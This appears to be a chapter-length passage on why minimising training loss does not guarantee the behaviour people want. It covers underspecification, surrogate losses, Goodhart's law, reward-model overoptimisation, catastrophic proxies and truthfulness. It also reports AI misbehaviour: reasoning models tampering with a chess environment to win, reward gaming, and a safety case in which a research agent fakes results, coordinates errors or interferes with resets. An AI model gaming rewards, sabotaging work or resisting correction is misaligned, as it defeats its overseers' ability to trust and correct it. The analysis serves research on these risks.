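### Inputs that training never included

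In the density-ratio bound, K is infinite for an input with no probability in training, so neither the bound nor the consistency theorems determine what the predictor outputs for it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Its two parameters are the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the average number of days D that they remain infectious (unrelated to the D above). In the first weeks almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not the two parameters separately.

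For example, β = 0.6 with D = 2 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both give growth of about 10% a day and fit the early data equally well. In a city of a million people, the first pair implies a peak of about 15,000 simultaneous infections, and the second a peak of about 300,000. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the model itself, so the model could represent the true epidemic exactly. The forecast still depended on the fitting program's starting value of D.

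Training data can lack what statisticians call positivity, which means that some cases needed to tell two explanations apart have no chance of appearing in the data. Epidemiologists deal with this by using other evidence, such as measurements of how long patients remain infectious. But someone training a network with billions of parameters rarely knows which measurement is missing.

### Equal scores, different predictors

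D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors with about the same held-out performance. A sound predictor and an unsound one then score equally well, and which one the developer gets depends on chance. They distinguish this from cases in which a predictor must rely on a misleading feature to reach a low loss. One network that diagnosed skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious ones. The marks did predict cancer in the training images, so every well-trained network would probably use them.

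Researchers detect underspecification by repeating the training with a different random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the order of the examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the usual test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the copies on pairs of sentences with subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

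A year later, D'Amour and colleagues reported similar experiments with images, medical records and text. In one, they trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet and tested the copies on distorted photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that shows familiar objects in varied settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies (points) |
|---|---|---|
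| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Strongly changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Strong pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Strongly changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |

The 50 copies' scores varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images did little to predict its score on pixelated ones. But the average score fell by 56 points, far more than the copies differed from one another, so choosing the best seed would have made up little of the drop. Underspecification explains the differences between copies, but much less of the drop they shared.

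D'Amour and colleagues tested ten copies of a system for detecting eye disease in retinal photographs. The copies did about equally well on the standard test, but their performance diverged on images from a type of camera that was absent from training. Two of them had almost identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth. They also analysed a simplified network mathematically. For each trained copy, they could construct a small shift of the inputs that tripled its error but hardly affected another copy trained from different random starting weights.

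Newer work finds the same pattern in language models. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared copies of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters throughout training. While the loss fell steadily, the copies' predictions became more alike as they learned how common each word is, then less alike once they started to use context. Later the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest hardly did. By the end, the copies agreed well on frequent words, but on rare words they agreed less than before training, when every copy gave all words about the same probability. Two different forecasts can't both equal the true probability, so at least some copies were less accurate on rare words than their average loss suggested, because rare words count least in that average. The trend with size is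 encouraging, but these models are tiny by current standards.

Safety behaviour also varies with the random seed. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same fine-tuning of a small Llama model gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. Fine-tuning made every model tested substantially more harmful, and the seed affected only how much. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) concludes that, in medical imaging, if two copies of one model can differ significantly, a comparison of two different models needs stronger evidence than the usual statistical tests require.

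Models with equal scores can also respond differently to more training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) gave copies of a partly trained billion-parameter model different text for the last portion of pretraining. One copy read ordinary web pages, and another read harmful requests with critiques of unsafe answers. After identical instruction training, the two scored within about a point of each other at following instructions, refusing harmful requests and answering knowledge questions, so a developer could not have told them apart from those scores alone. Both copies were then trained on the same pairs of better and worse answers. The web copy's refusal rate fell by 32.2 points and the safety copy's by 24.0. The copies differed in their training data, not just their random seed, and the effect almost vanished when the last portion was only a few hundredths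 of a percent of the earlier training.

### Easy questions, sixteen times in a row

The strongest models of late 2026 make far fewer mistakes than the models in most of these studies, but a high average score still hides questions they answer unreliably. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues used these answers to estimate how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row.

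The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got 16 out of 16 right 85.8% of the time. Small differences between models on a single try became large when all 16 answers had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on all 16.

How errors cluster matters as much as how many there are. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors were independent, it would get 16 tries in a row right about 70% of the time, but the actual rate was 92.4%. Nearly all its errors were on about 2% of the questions, which it almost always or always got wrong, so asking it again would rarely reveal a mistake. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

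A model's success on one question was also weak evidence that it would succeed on the question's variants. Among the 12 best models, most question families with any failures had them on only one of the four variants. Models from different companies often failed on the same variant. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed one question, while the other three caused few errors. Disagreement between models is a useful warning sign on unfamiliar inputs, but models can also agree on a wrong answer.

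Some errors look like the result of learning from averages. In 8% of wrong answers, the model overlooked a changed detail and solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. Most wrong answers (73%) came from vision errors, and extra reasoning time helped much less with vision than with text.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question in the exam only if at least one earlier model had failed it at least once, so these figures do not estimate how often the models fail on everyday questions. Individual human testers, working without tools, got 90.8% of the original questions right on one try, and nobody measured how often a person would get all 16 right. The exam does show that a model can have a 97% success rate and still be almost certain to fail particular easy questions.

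### When a small error rate is enough

An average is the right measure for many purposes. A spam filter that misfiles one message in a thousand is a good filter, because no single message matters much and the user can look in the spam folder. More generally, if the harm on each input is at most C times the excess loss on that input, the average harm is at most C × e. The cable example does not fit this rule, because a nat of excess loss about a cable does far more harm than a nat about a train.

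When a single error can be a disaster, showing that a predictor is safe takes a different kind of evidence from a low average loss. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that a score of 99.9% is less informative for safety than the 0.1% of cases that failed. Testing alone can rule out only fairly common failures. If n random trials all succeed, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, since (1 − 3/n)^n is about 5%. Establishing a rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure, all drawn from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie offers this as an analogy, not a target, because AI lacks aviation's accident statistics and well-defined failure modes.

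Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) make the most developed case for relying on a small error rate in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The developer trains the agent through debates between two copies of it, with rewards from a simulated human judge. If this works, the agent errs in at most a small share ε of its actions, and training continues during use to keep that share small. They argue that successful sabotage would take at least Z bad actions, and that an agent with error rate ε will not take that many in one run.

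The argument needs what they call a low-stakes context, a concept they take from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost and k the number of decisions before the next retraining. The context is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. Over T decisions, the total loss compared with an ideal system is then at most of the order of

ρk√T + ρεT.

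The first term is the harm from noticing errors late, and it shrinks per decision as T grows. The second is the harm from errors that training leaves in place, and it grows in proportion to T. Both are tolerable if ρ is small. If one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the total at stake and the bound is useless.

To keep ρ small, the imagined agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. The developer resets it after each run of, say, 12 hours, and further rounds of debate check the research paper it sends out.

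One objection is that errors may be coordinated. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, or ten errors on average, and sabotage requires 30 errors. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in one run is about one in four million. But an agent that makes no errors in two runs out of three and 30 well-chosen errors in the third has the same error rate, and its chance of sabotage in a given run is one in three, the maximum possible under Markov's inequality. Ordinary causes can produce such clusters, as the repeated failures in Kelly's exam show, and a model with a goal of its own might produce them deliberately.

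Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as it could, as if a skilled adversary had chosen it. The resets are meant to stop errors from adding up across runs. They concede that the agent might interfere with the resets, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they come from the same model. Small distortions in many papers could also mislead researchers over a long period. Even if runs were perfectly isolated, the argument would require a limit on the number of errors within each run, which an error rate averaged over many runs does not provide.

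They don't think current techniques can support a strong version of the argument, and they expect the low-stakes assumption to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. For those systems they hope, among other things, that human judges miss mainly minor errors, so that the errors left after training are harmless. That may be true, but a bound on the error rate gives no reason to believe it, because the bound is the same whether the remaining errors concern trains or cables.

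## If the loss is a stand-in for what we want, does minimising it still help?

The guarantees so far concern the loss that training minimises, but that loss is usually a stand-in for what people want from a predictor, such as few mistakes or good advice. For one large class of stand-ins, theorems show that minimising the loss also achieves the real aim. Most others have no such theorem, and lowering the loss can eventually make the predictor worse at what people want.

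### Why developers do not minimise the error rate

Someone who uses a spam filter wants it to misfile few messages, but gradient descent can't minimise the error rate directly. A small change in the parameters usually changes none of the filter's decisions, so the error rate is flat almost everywhere and gradient descent has no slope to follow. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, explain that developers use a surrogate loss when the real target is intractable to optimise or lacks a property such as differentiability.

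For a yes-or-no decision, let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the predictor output a score f whose sign is its answer. The product yf is then positive when the answer is right. Two common surrogates are

logistic loss = ln(1 + e^(−yf)) and hinge loss = max(0, 1 − yf).

Both are convex (bowl-shaped) functions of the score, which makes them much easier to minimise. The logistic loss equals the log loss of a forecaster who gives the label +1 a probability of q = 1/(1 + e^(−f)).

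A surrogate is classification-calibrated if, on any input where one label is likelier than the other, every score with the wrong sign has an expected surrogate loss clearly above the minimum. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, showed that a convex loss has this property exactly when it is differentiable at yf = 0 and slopes downwards there. The logistic and hinge losses both pass. For any calibrated loss, they proved that

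ψ(excess error) ≤ excess surrogate risk,

where excess error is the error rate minus the lowest possible one, and ψ is a function that depends on the loss.

The proof for convex losses is short. If an input has label +1 with probability p, a classifier that picks the less likely label is wrong more often than the best one by |2p − 1|. The function ψ(t) is the smallest extra surrogate loss that a wrong-sign score can have when |2p − 1| = t. On each input, ψ of the excess error is therefore at most the excess surrogate loss by definition, and because ψ is convex, the same holds for averages. For the hinge loss, ψ(t) = t, so the excess error is at most the excess hinge loss.

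A loss can look reasonable without being calibrated. Suppose an input has three possible labels, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. One popular extension of the hinge loss to several classes equals 1 minus the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring other label, or zero if that lead is at least 1. Its expected value is lowest when all three labels get the same score, so even minimising it perfectly doesn't identify the most likely label.

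Changing the target can also remove the guarantee. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds* (2025) considers classifiers that must stay right when an opponent slightly alters the input. Its condition for a loss φ to be consistent for this task is that, for some score a, the average of φ(a) and φ(−a) is lower than φ(0). No convex loss meets this condition, because the average of a convex function's values at a and −a is never below its value at 0.

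### How much error a small excess log loss allows

For log loss, the link to the error rate follows from Pinsker's inequality, by which the excess log loss on an input is at least 2(p − q)², where p is the true probability and q the stated one. A forecaster picks the wrong label only if p and q lie on opposite sides of one half, so |2p − 1| is then at most 2|p − q|. Combining the two and averaging over inputs gives

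excess error ≤ √(2 × excess log loss).

An excess log loss of 0.02 nats therefore still allows an excess error of up to 20 percentage points, and the actual error can come close to that limit. Suppose it rains on 60% of mornings whatever the sky looks like, and a forecaster always gives rain a 49.9% chance. Her excess log loss is just over 0.02. Because her forecast is below 50%, she always bets on a dry day and is wrong 60% of the time, compared with 40% for someone who always bets on rain.

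The same bound holds for any number of labels. Chinchilla's estimated excess loss is about 0.16 nats per token, so the bound allows its top prediction for the next token to be wrong over 50 percentage points more often than the best possible guess. The true figure is surely much smaller, but we can't infer that from the loss alone.

The bound improves when few cases are close calls, which Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe call low noise in *Large margin classifiers*. If every true probability is at most 20% or at least 80%, the bound on excess error is proportional to the excess log loss instead of its square root, and an excess log loss of 0.02 allows an excess error of less than 7 percentage points.

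Without such an assumption, the square root is unavoidable for a wide range of smooth losses. Mao and colleagues prove this for the losses normally used to train neural networks, including log loss with many classes. The hinge loss avoids the square root, but its best score is +1 or −1 for any probability other than one half, so the score doesn't indicate how confident a prediction should be. The theorem also assumes that the loss curves in a particular way, and *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) proposes smooth losses with a linear rate.

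### The guarantee can fail in a limited family

Bartlett's inequality compares a predictor with the best that any function could achieve. Developers search a limited family of predictors, and minimising the surrogate loss within that family can select a less accurate one. Suppose the family contains only two of the rain forecasters from the first section, the overconfident one and the one who ignores the sky. Minimising log loss then selects the second, who predicts the right outcome 30 percentage points less often. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because both forecasters' log loss is nearly 0.3 nats above the optimum, which is enough to allow that difference in accuracy.

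Philip Long and Rocco Servedio found in 2013 that the failure can be more drastic. As Mao and colleagues describe it, minimising a calibrated loss can leave a constant error rate in cases where minimising an uncalibrated one brings the error close to zero. Pranjal Awasthi, Anqi Mao and Mehryar Mohri, with others, have since developed guarantees for a specific family H, which they call H-consistency bounds. These have the form

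excess error within H + M₀ ≤ Γ(excess surrogate risk within H + M₁),

where Γ is a function that plays the part of the inverse of ψ. M₀ and M₁ are minimisability gaps, for the error rate and the surrogate. Each is the difference between the risk of the best single predictor in the family and the average risk if one could pick a different member of the family for every input. A gap is never larger than the approximation error, and both gaps are zero if the family contains every function.

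For example, the family of all forecasters that ignore the sky has a gap of 0.275 for log loss and 0.30 for the error rate. With Γ(t) = √(2t), the bound allows an excess error within the family of up to √0.55 − 0.30, or 44 percentage points, even when the log loss is minimised exactly. The forecaster that minimises log loss gives a 45% chance of rain every day, so it always predicts dry weather and has the lowest error rate in the family. The bound is loose because it must also hold for distributions where minimising log loss works less well. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) combines such bounds with generalisation bounds like those discussed earlier to cover predictors trained on a finite sample.

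In practice, when the family of predictors is rich and a predictor's log loss is nearly optimal, its error rate is nearly optimal too. Log loss is therefore a well-founded stand-in for error rate.

### A proxy that is never far off

Most things people want from an AI system have no such theorem. No formula connects a grader's score to good advice, or the probability of the next word to the truth. But a very simple guarantee applies to any proxy M for any goal G, provided that they differ by at most e on every option. Let a be the option with the highest proxy value and b the one with the highest goal value. Then

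G(a) ≥ M(a) − e ≥ M(b) − e ≥ G(b) − 2e.

The first and last steps use the limit on the gap, and the middle step holds because a has the highest proxy value. If every restaurant's rating is within half a star of its true quality, the top-rated restaurant is at most one star worse than the best. This holds however many restaurants there are and however hard anyone searches for the highest rating. The consistency theorems use the same argument, with the training loss as a proxy for population risk.

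The guarantee does not require the gap between the proxy and what we want to be small everywhere. The optimiser loses at most the amount by which the proxy overrates the chosen option plus the amount by which it underrates the best one. The proxy can be badly wrong about other options without doing any harm. However, optimising for high proxy values favours overrated options, so a small average gap is not enough.

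### When the gap has no limit

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers try to use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) ask when this is true. They write the proxy as the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ, and model optimisation as picking at random among options whose proxy value is above a threshold m. Stronger optimisation means a higher m.

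Suppose the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error is independent of it. An option with a goal of 0 passes the threshold if its error exceeds m, while an option with a goal of 1 passes if its error exceeds m − 1. The table shows how many times more likely the second option is to pass, for a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, an exponential error with a mean of 1, and a power-law error whose chance of exceeding x is 1/x³.

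| Error | Threshold 2 | Threshold 5 | Threshold 10 | Average goal under ever stronger optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.0 | 110 | 15,000 | Approaches 1, the maximum |
| Exponential | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | Levels off at 0.58 |
| Power law | 8.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | Rises, then falls back towards 0.5 |

The options with the highest proxy values are still mostly good when the error is normally distributed, because enormous errors are so rare. If the error follows a power law, enormous errors are common enough to account for nearly all the highest proxy values, so those values carry almost no information about the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also prove that if the goal has a power-law distribution with a sufficiently thicker tail than the error, the highest proxy values remain an excellent guide to the goal.

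In the power-law row, the average goal ends at 0.5, which is what a random choice would achieve. As long as the error is independent of the goal, optimisation can't do worse than that, because better options are at least as likely as worse ones to pass any threshold. Optimisation can lose all its earlier gains, but it does worse than a random choice only if bad options have larger upward errors than good ones.

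El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but has a thicker tail where the goal is worse. Optimising the proxy more strongly then lowers the average goal value without limit. They also simulate a recommender system tuned with a proxy that underestimates how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 settings, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the highest proxy value had a goal value of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting.

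When the goal and the proxy's error depend on each other, the thickness of the error's tail doesn't by itself determine whether optimising the proxy helps. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) consider a case where both are normally distributed. If the goal varies more than the error, optimisation still raises the goal without limit, even though the goal's correlation with the proxy among the top options goes to zero. They call this benign. In another of their examples, where large errors come mostly with low goal values, optimisation drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a thinner tail.

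### Reward models

Researchers were able to measure the effect in language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model trained on people's choices between answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and trained smaller proxy models on its labels for pairs of answers. They could then measure the true reward at every stage of optimisation, which would have been very expensive with human judges.

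They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With d as the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model, the gold reward followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Both curves rise, peak and fall. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers fitted the formula to samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

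Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better results, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked like stopping early and did not improve the reward at a given distance from that model. Weak evidence also suggested that two reward models with the same held-out loss were equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of data. If this holds more widely, a lower loss helps even when the loss is a stand-in for what we want, because it makes the peak higher and moves it further out.

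A reward model's held-out loss measures its errors on ordinary answers, but optimisation changes which answers come up. Best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as common, so by the density-ratio bound in the last section, the average size of the reward model's errors can be up to n times as large. Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors would have produced a steady rise, so the fall must come from thicker tails or another kind of failure.

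These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, but the same pattern appeared in later experiments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. These methods have no separate reward model to exploit, yet the curve for reinforcement learning fitted their results well. Correcting for a preference for long answers did not remove the problem.

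How far to optimise depends on the data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a ceiling for a simplified model in which the true rewards of answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

K is the permitted divergence from the original model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the data's ceiling by only 37%. The formula suggests letting K grow with the logarithm of M. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the best achievable reward grew roughly as the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about as well.

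In the constructions that come close to this ceiling, more optimisation never does harm. Their proxy is the average true reward given all the comparisons, so the expected reward of any option the optimiser picks equals its proxy score. An option with little evidence behind it gets a score near the average. A neural reward model has no such guarantee, and it can give a very high score to an answer unlike anything in its data. Researchers have tried to correct this by combining several reward models or by lowering uncertain scores. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that both help, though one of the studies they list concludes that combining models reduces the problem without eliminating it.

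### An argument for limiting optimisation

Maier and colleagues build a general case against strong optimisation on results like these. Their argument runs as follows.

1. Training never quite reaches the optimum of its objective, as the first section explained.
2. The objective never fully captures what the developer wants. Human preferences are vague, depend on context and differ between people, and even one person's are often inconsistent.
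3. There is therefore always a gap between proxy and goal, and nobody knows its distribution, because nobody can write the goal down.
4. Optimisation stays useful only if the gap has a thinner tail than the goal. For a general-purpose system this is unlikely, since the gap can grow in any of the many respects that the proxy leaves out. Harm from further optimisation is therefore a plausible default.
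5. Nobody can tell in advance where the harm begins.
6. In a system that acts on its own, the harm would include resistance to correction, because staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal.
7. Developers therefore need a principled limit on optimisation. They could stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict what the model can represent.

There is surely always a gap between the loss and what we want, but a gap that is small for every option does little harm, so its existence alone does not show that optimisation will fail. The argument that it will fail depends mainly on the claim that harm is the default, which has little support. Not knowing how the tail of the gap's distribution behaves is no evidence that the tail is heavy. The theorems cover a few distributions, and for some of them the proxy works well however hard one optimises.

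Papers also differ on what makes Goodhart's law "strong". El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the word when the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top options. In their example with an evenly spread goal and a power-law error, this happens even though the average goal value falls only to that of a random choice. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve the word for cases in which the goal falls to its minimum. Maier and colleagues draw on both papers, but a thick tail alone only brings the goal down to the random-choice average. To show that it falls to its minimum, they would need to show that the worst options are also the most overrated.

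There is some evidence of this in particular systems. Maier and colleagues mention a boat-racing program that circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race, and reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which often tampered with a chess environment to register a win when the opponent was too strong. These cheating strategies score well because they skip the real task, so the error does depend on the goal. The examples show that the failure is a real danger when a system can search widely for high scores, but not how often it happens, because people seldom collect examples of success.

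El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results support the claim that nobody can locate the turning point from the correlation alone. They suggest that even when a proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal, it may be unwise to select more narrowly than the top 14% for some thick-tailed errors. With normal errors and the same correlation, optimisation can go almost arbitrarily far. But developers can look for the turning point by asking people to judge fresh outputs at each stage. This works when the damage is visible and reversible. If the first sign of trouble could be a disaster, or if the system can deceive its judges, it makes more sense to set a limit in advance.

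Finally, "optimisation" has two meanings in the argument. Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower a loss, while an agent chooses actions to bring about some state of the world. A weather model with a very low loss has been heavily optimised, but it doesn't choose actions to change the weather. The conclusion about loss of control requires a trained system that itself pursues goals.

### Catastrophic proxies

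Two formal results from 2026 concern agents of this second kind. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how closely an agent's values must match human values to rule out catastrophe. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it ever more strongly reduces human value to its lowest possible level.

One example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which gives four possible states. An agent agrees with people about how good three of the states are but rates the fourth, a crash, highest. It is right about 75% of the states but will still cause the crash. With more switches, the number of states grows exponentially, so disagreement about a smaller share of them is enough for catastrophe.

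In a continuous world, no amount of average agreement is enough. For any continuous human value function, an agent's values can match it everywhere except for a spike at the state that people consider worst. The spike can be arbitrarily thin, so the agent's values can pass any test that limits how often they disagree with people's. If the spike covers a billionth of the states, a million random checks will miss it 99.9% of the time. This result doesn't contradict the simple lemma above, because the lemma requires a small gap on every option and the gap at the spike is as large as it can be.

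Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They describe the spike as not particularly natural. Estimating its probability would require a theory of which value functions training tends to produce.

Another of their results holds without a spike. Suppose an agent cares about everything people care about, but weighs it differently. A restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction might give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. Optimising this kind of proxy can bring human value down to a given level if and only if a state that bad lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where nothing can improve without something else getting worse. Large losses of human value can therefore happen even when the set of possible states isn't oddly shaped, as it would have to be for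 a complete catastrophe.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, go further and argue that catastrophe is the normal result for a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes. They prove a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences a safe objective must contain:

bits required ≥ (1/p) × D.

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome if it tried. D measures how far the acceptable level of value is above what an agent would achieve by pursuing an unrelated objective. Suppose the maximum value is 1, the acceptable level is 0.5, and an unrelated objective yields one millionth. Then D is about 9 bits, and if p is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 9 billion bits.

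That is about a gigabyte, far more than people supply in typical preference data but much less than the text developers use to train language models. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be vastly larger. They suggest that describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and that an agent might need millions or billions of alternatives in case it can't achieve the first ones.

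The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is terrible learns nothing about similar ones. Human values are not independent in this way, and a learner can generalise from examples. An extension of the theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of outcomes but not at all between them, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be prohibitive. That conclusion seems premature, because a few general principles might cover most groups. The result also does not cover objectives that score actions directly, such as imitating what people do, or objectives that people keep correcting while the agent works.

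### What a limit can guarantee

Both papers support limiting how hard an agent optimises. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, optimising even an objective with very little information about people's preferences can do better than an uninformed baseline, if the optimisation is weak enough. The theorem shows that a suitable objective and optimisation strength exist, but not how to find them.

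Cross and colleagues point to quantilisers, a design that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantiliser starts from a source of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. It picks at random from the top fraction q of these actions, ranked by the proxy, instead of taking the very best. Any particular action then becomes at most 1/q times as common as before, so

expected harm ≤ (expected harm of an ordinary action) / q.

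If one ordinary action in a billion is disastrous and q is 1%, the chance of disaster is at most one in ten million. We can calculate this bound without knowing the tail of the error distribution or where the turning point lies. A cap on training loss would not give the same guarantee, because the loss does not determine how far a system's actions depart from ordinary ones.

The guarantee weakens quickly over long tasks. If an agent makes ten choices in a row with q at 10%, a sequence of actions can become ten billion times as common as before. A harmless-looking preference at each step could add up to a plan that no ordinary person would have carried out.

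## Does fitting text better make answers truer?

A low log loss is good evidence that a language model predicts the next token well. But the next token in its training data is whatever somebody wrote, so a model with the lowest possible loss would repeat people's mistakes as often as people make them.

### A myth on seven pages in ten

Suppose that many web pages give a figure for how long swallowed chewing gum stays in the stomach, and that 70% of them give seven years, which is a myth, while 30% give a day or two. The predictor with the lowest loss assigns a probability of 70% to the first continuation and 30% to the second, by the argument for proper scoring in the first section.

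| Predictor | Probability of the myth | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the pages | 70% | 0.611 |
| Undecided | 50% | 0.693 |
| Almost always gives the true answer | 1% | 3.227 |

The most truthful predictor has by far the highest loss. The predictor with the lowest loss repeats the myth in 70% of its answers if the software samples them at random from its probabilities, and in all of them if the software always picks the likelier continuation.

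A better model also uses the surrounding text. Suppose four fifths of the pages are forum posts and the rest are encyclopaedia articles, and that 85% of the posts and 10% of the articles repeat the myth. A model that learns to tell the two apart lowers its loss from 0.611 to 0.403. It then repeats the myth more often after forum-like text and much less often after encyclopaedia-like text, so the same fall in loss can make an answer falser or truer depending on which kind of text the user's question resembles.

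### Larger models and popular misconceptions

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) defined "imitative falsehoods" as false answers that are likely under the training distribution. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. They selected 437 of these by testing candidate questions on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, and keeping only those it did not consistently get right. The best model they tested answered 58% of the 817 questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

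Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than a model in the same family one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck.

The mirror question also shows a weakness of the measure, which counts any answer without a false statement as truthful, even "No comment". Vague answers raised the small models' scores, and only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative. But larger models also did worse when choosing between given answers, where a model can't gain by being vague. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, the larger models did better. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference.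 This is good evidence that the larger models were repeating myths, and that odd phrasing was not the only cause of their errors.

The trend did not last. Half a year later, Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla scored 43.6% on TruthfulQA, while Gopher, which took about as much computation to train, scored 29.5%. They attributed the improvement to better modelling of the pretraining text alone. Adding ten example questions to the prompt raised Chinchilla's score to 66.7%, a larger gain than switching from Gopher to Chinchilla had brought. One would expect this if the prompt determines which kind of page the model continues, although Lin's team suspected that scores with examples overstate truthfulness in real use.

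*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) finds a similar reversal in 14 model families. Among small models, truthfulness falls as reasoning improves, but beyond a certain size the two rise together. The turning point varies from 0.12 billion parameters in one family to 7 billion in another.

### Other cases of inverse scaling

On some tasks, performance gets worse as training loss falls, which researchers call inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023) ran a public contest to find such tasks and awarded prizes to 11 of 99 entries. In one winning task, models had to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake, and larger models corrected the mistake more often. In another, larger models tended to overlook the "not" in questions such as "A beagle is not a type of what?" Being better at predicting familiar text made the larger models worse at following instructions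 that departed from it.

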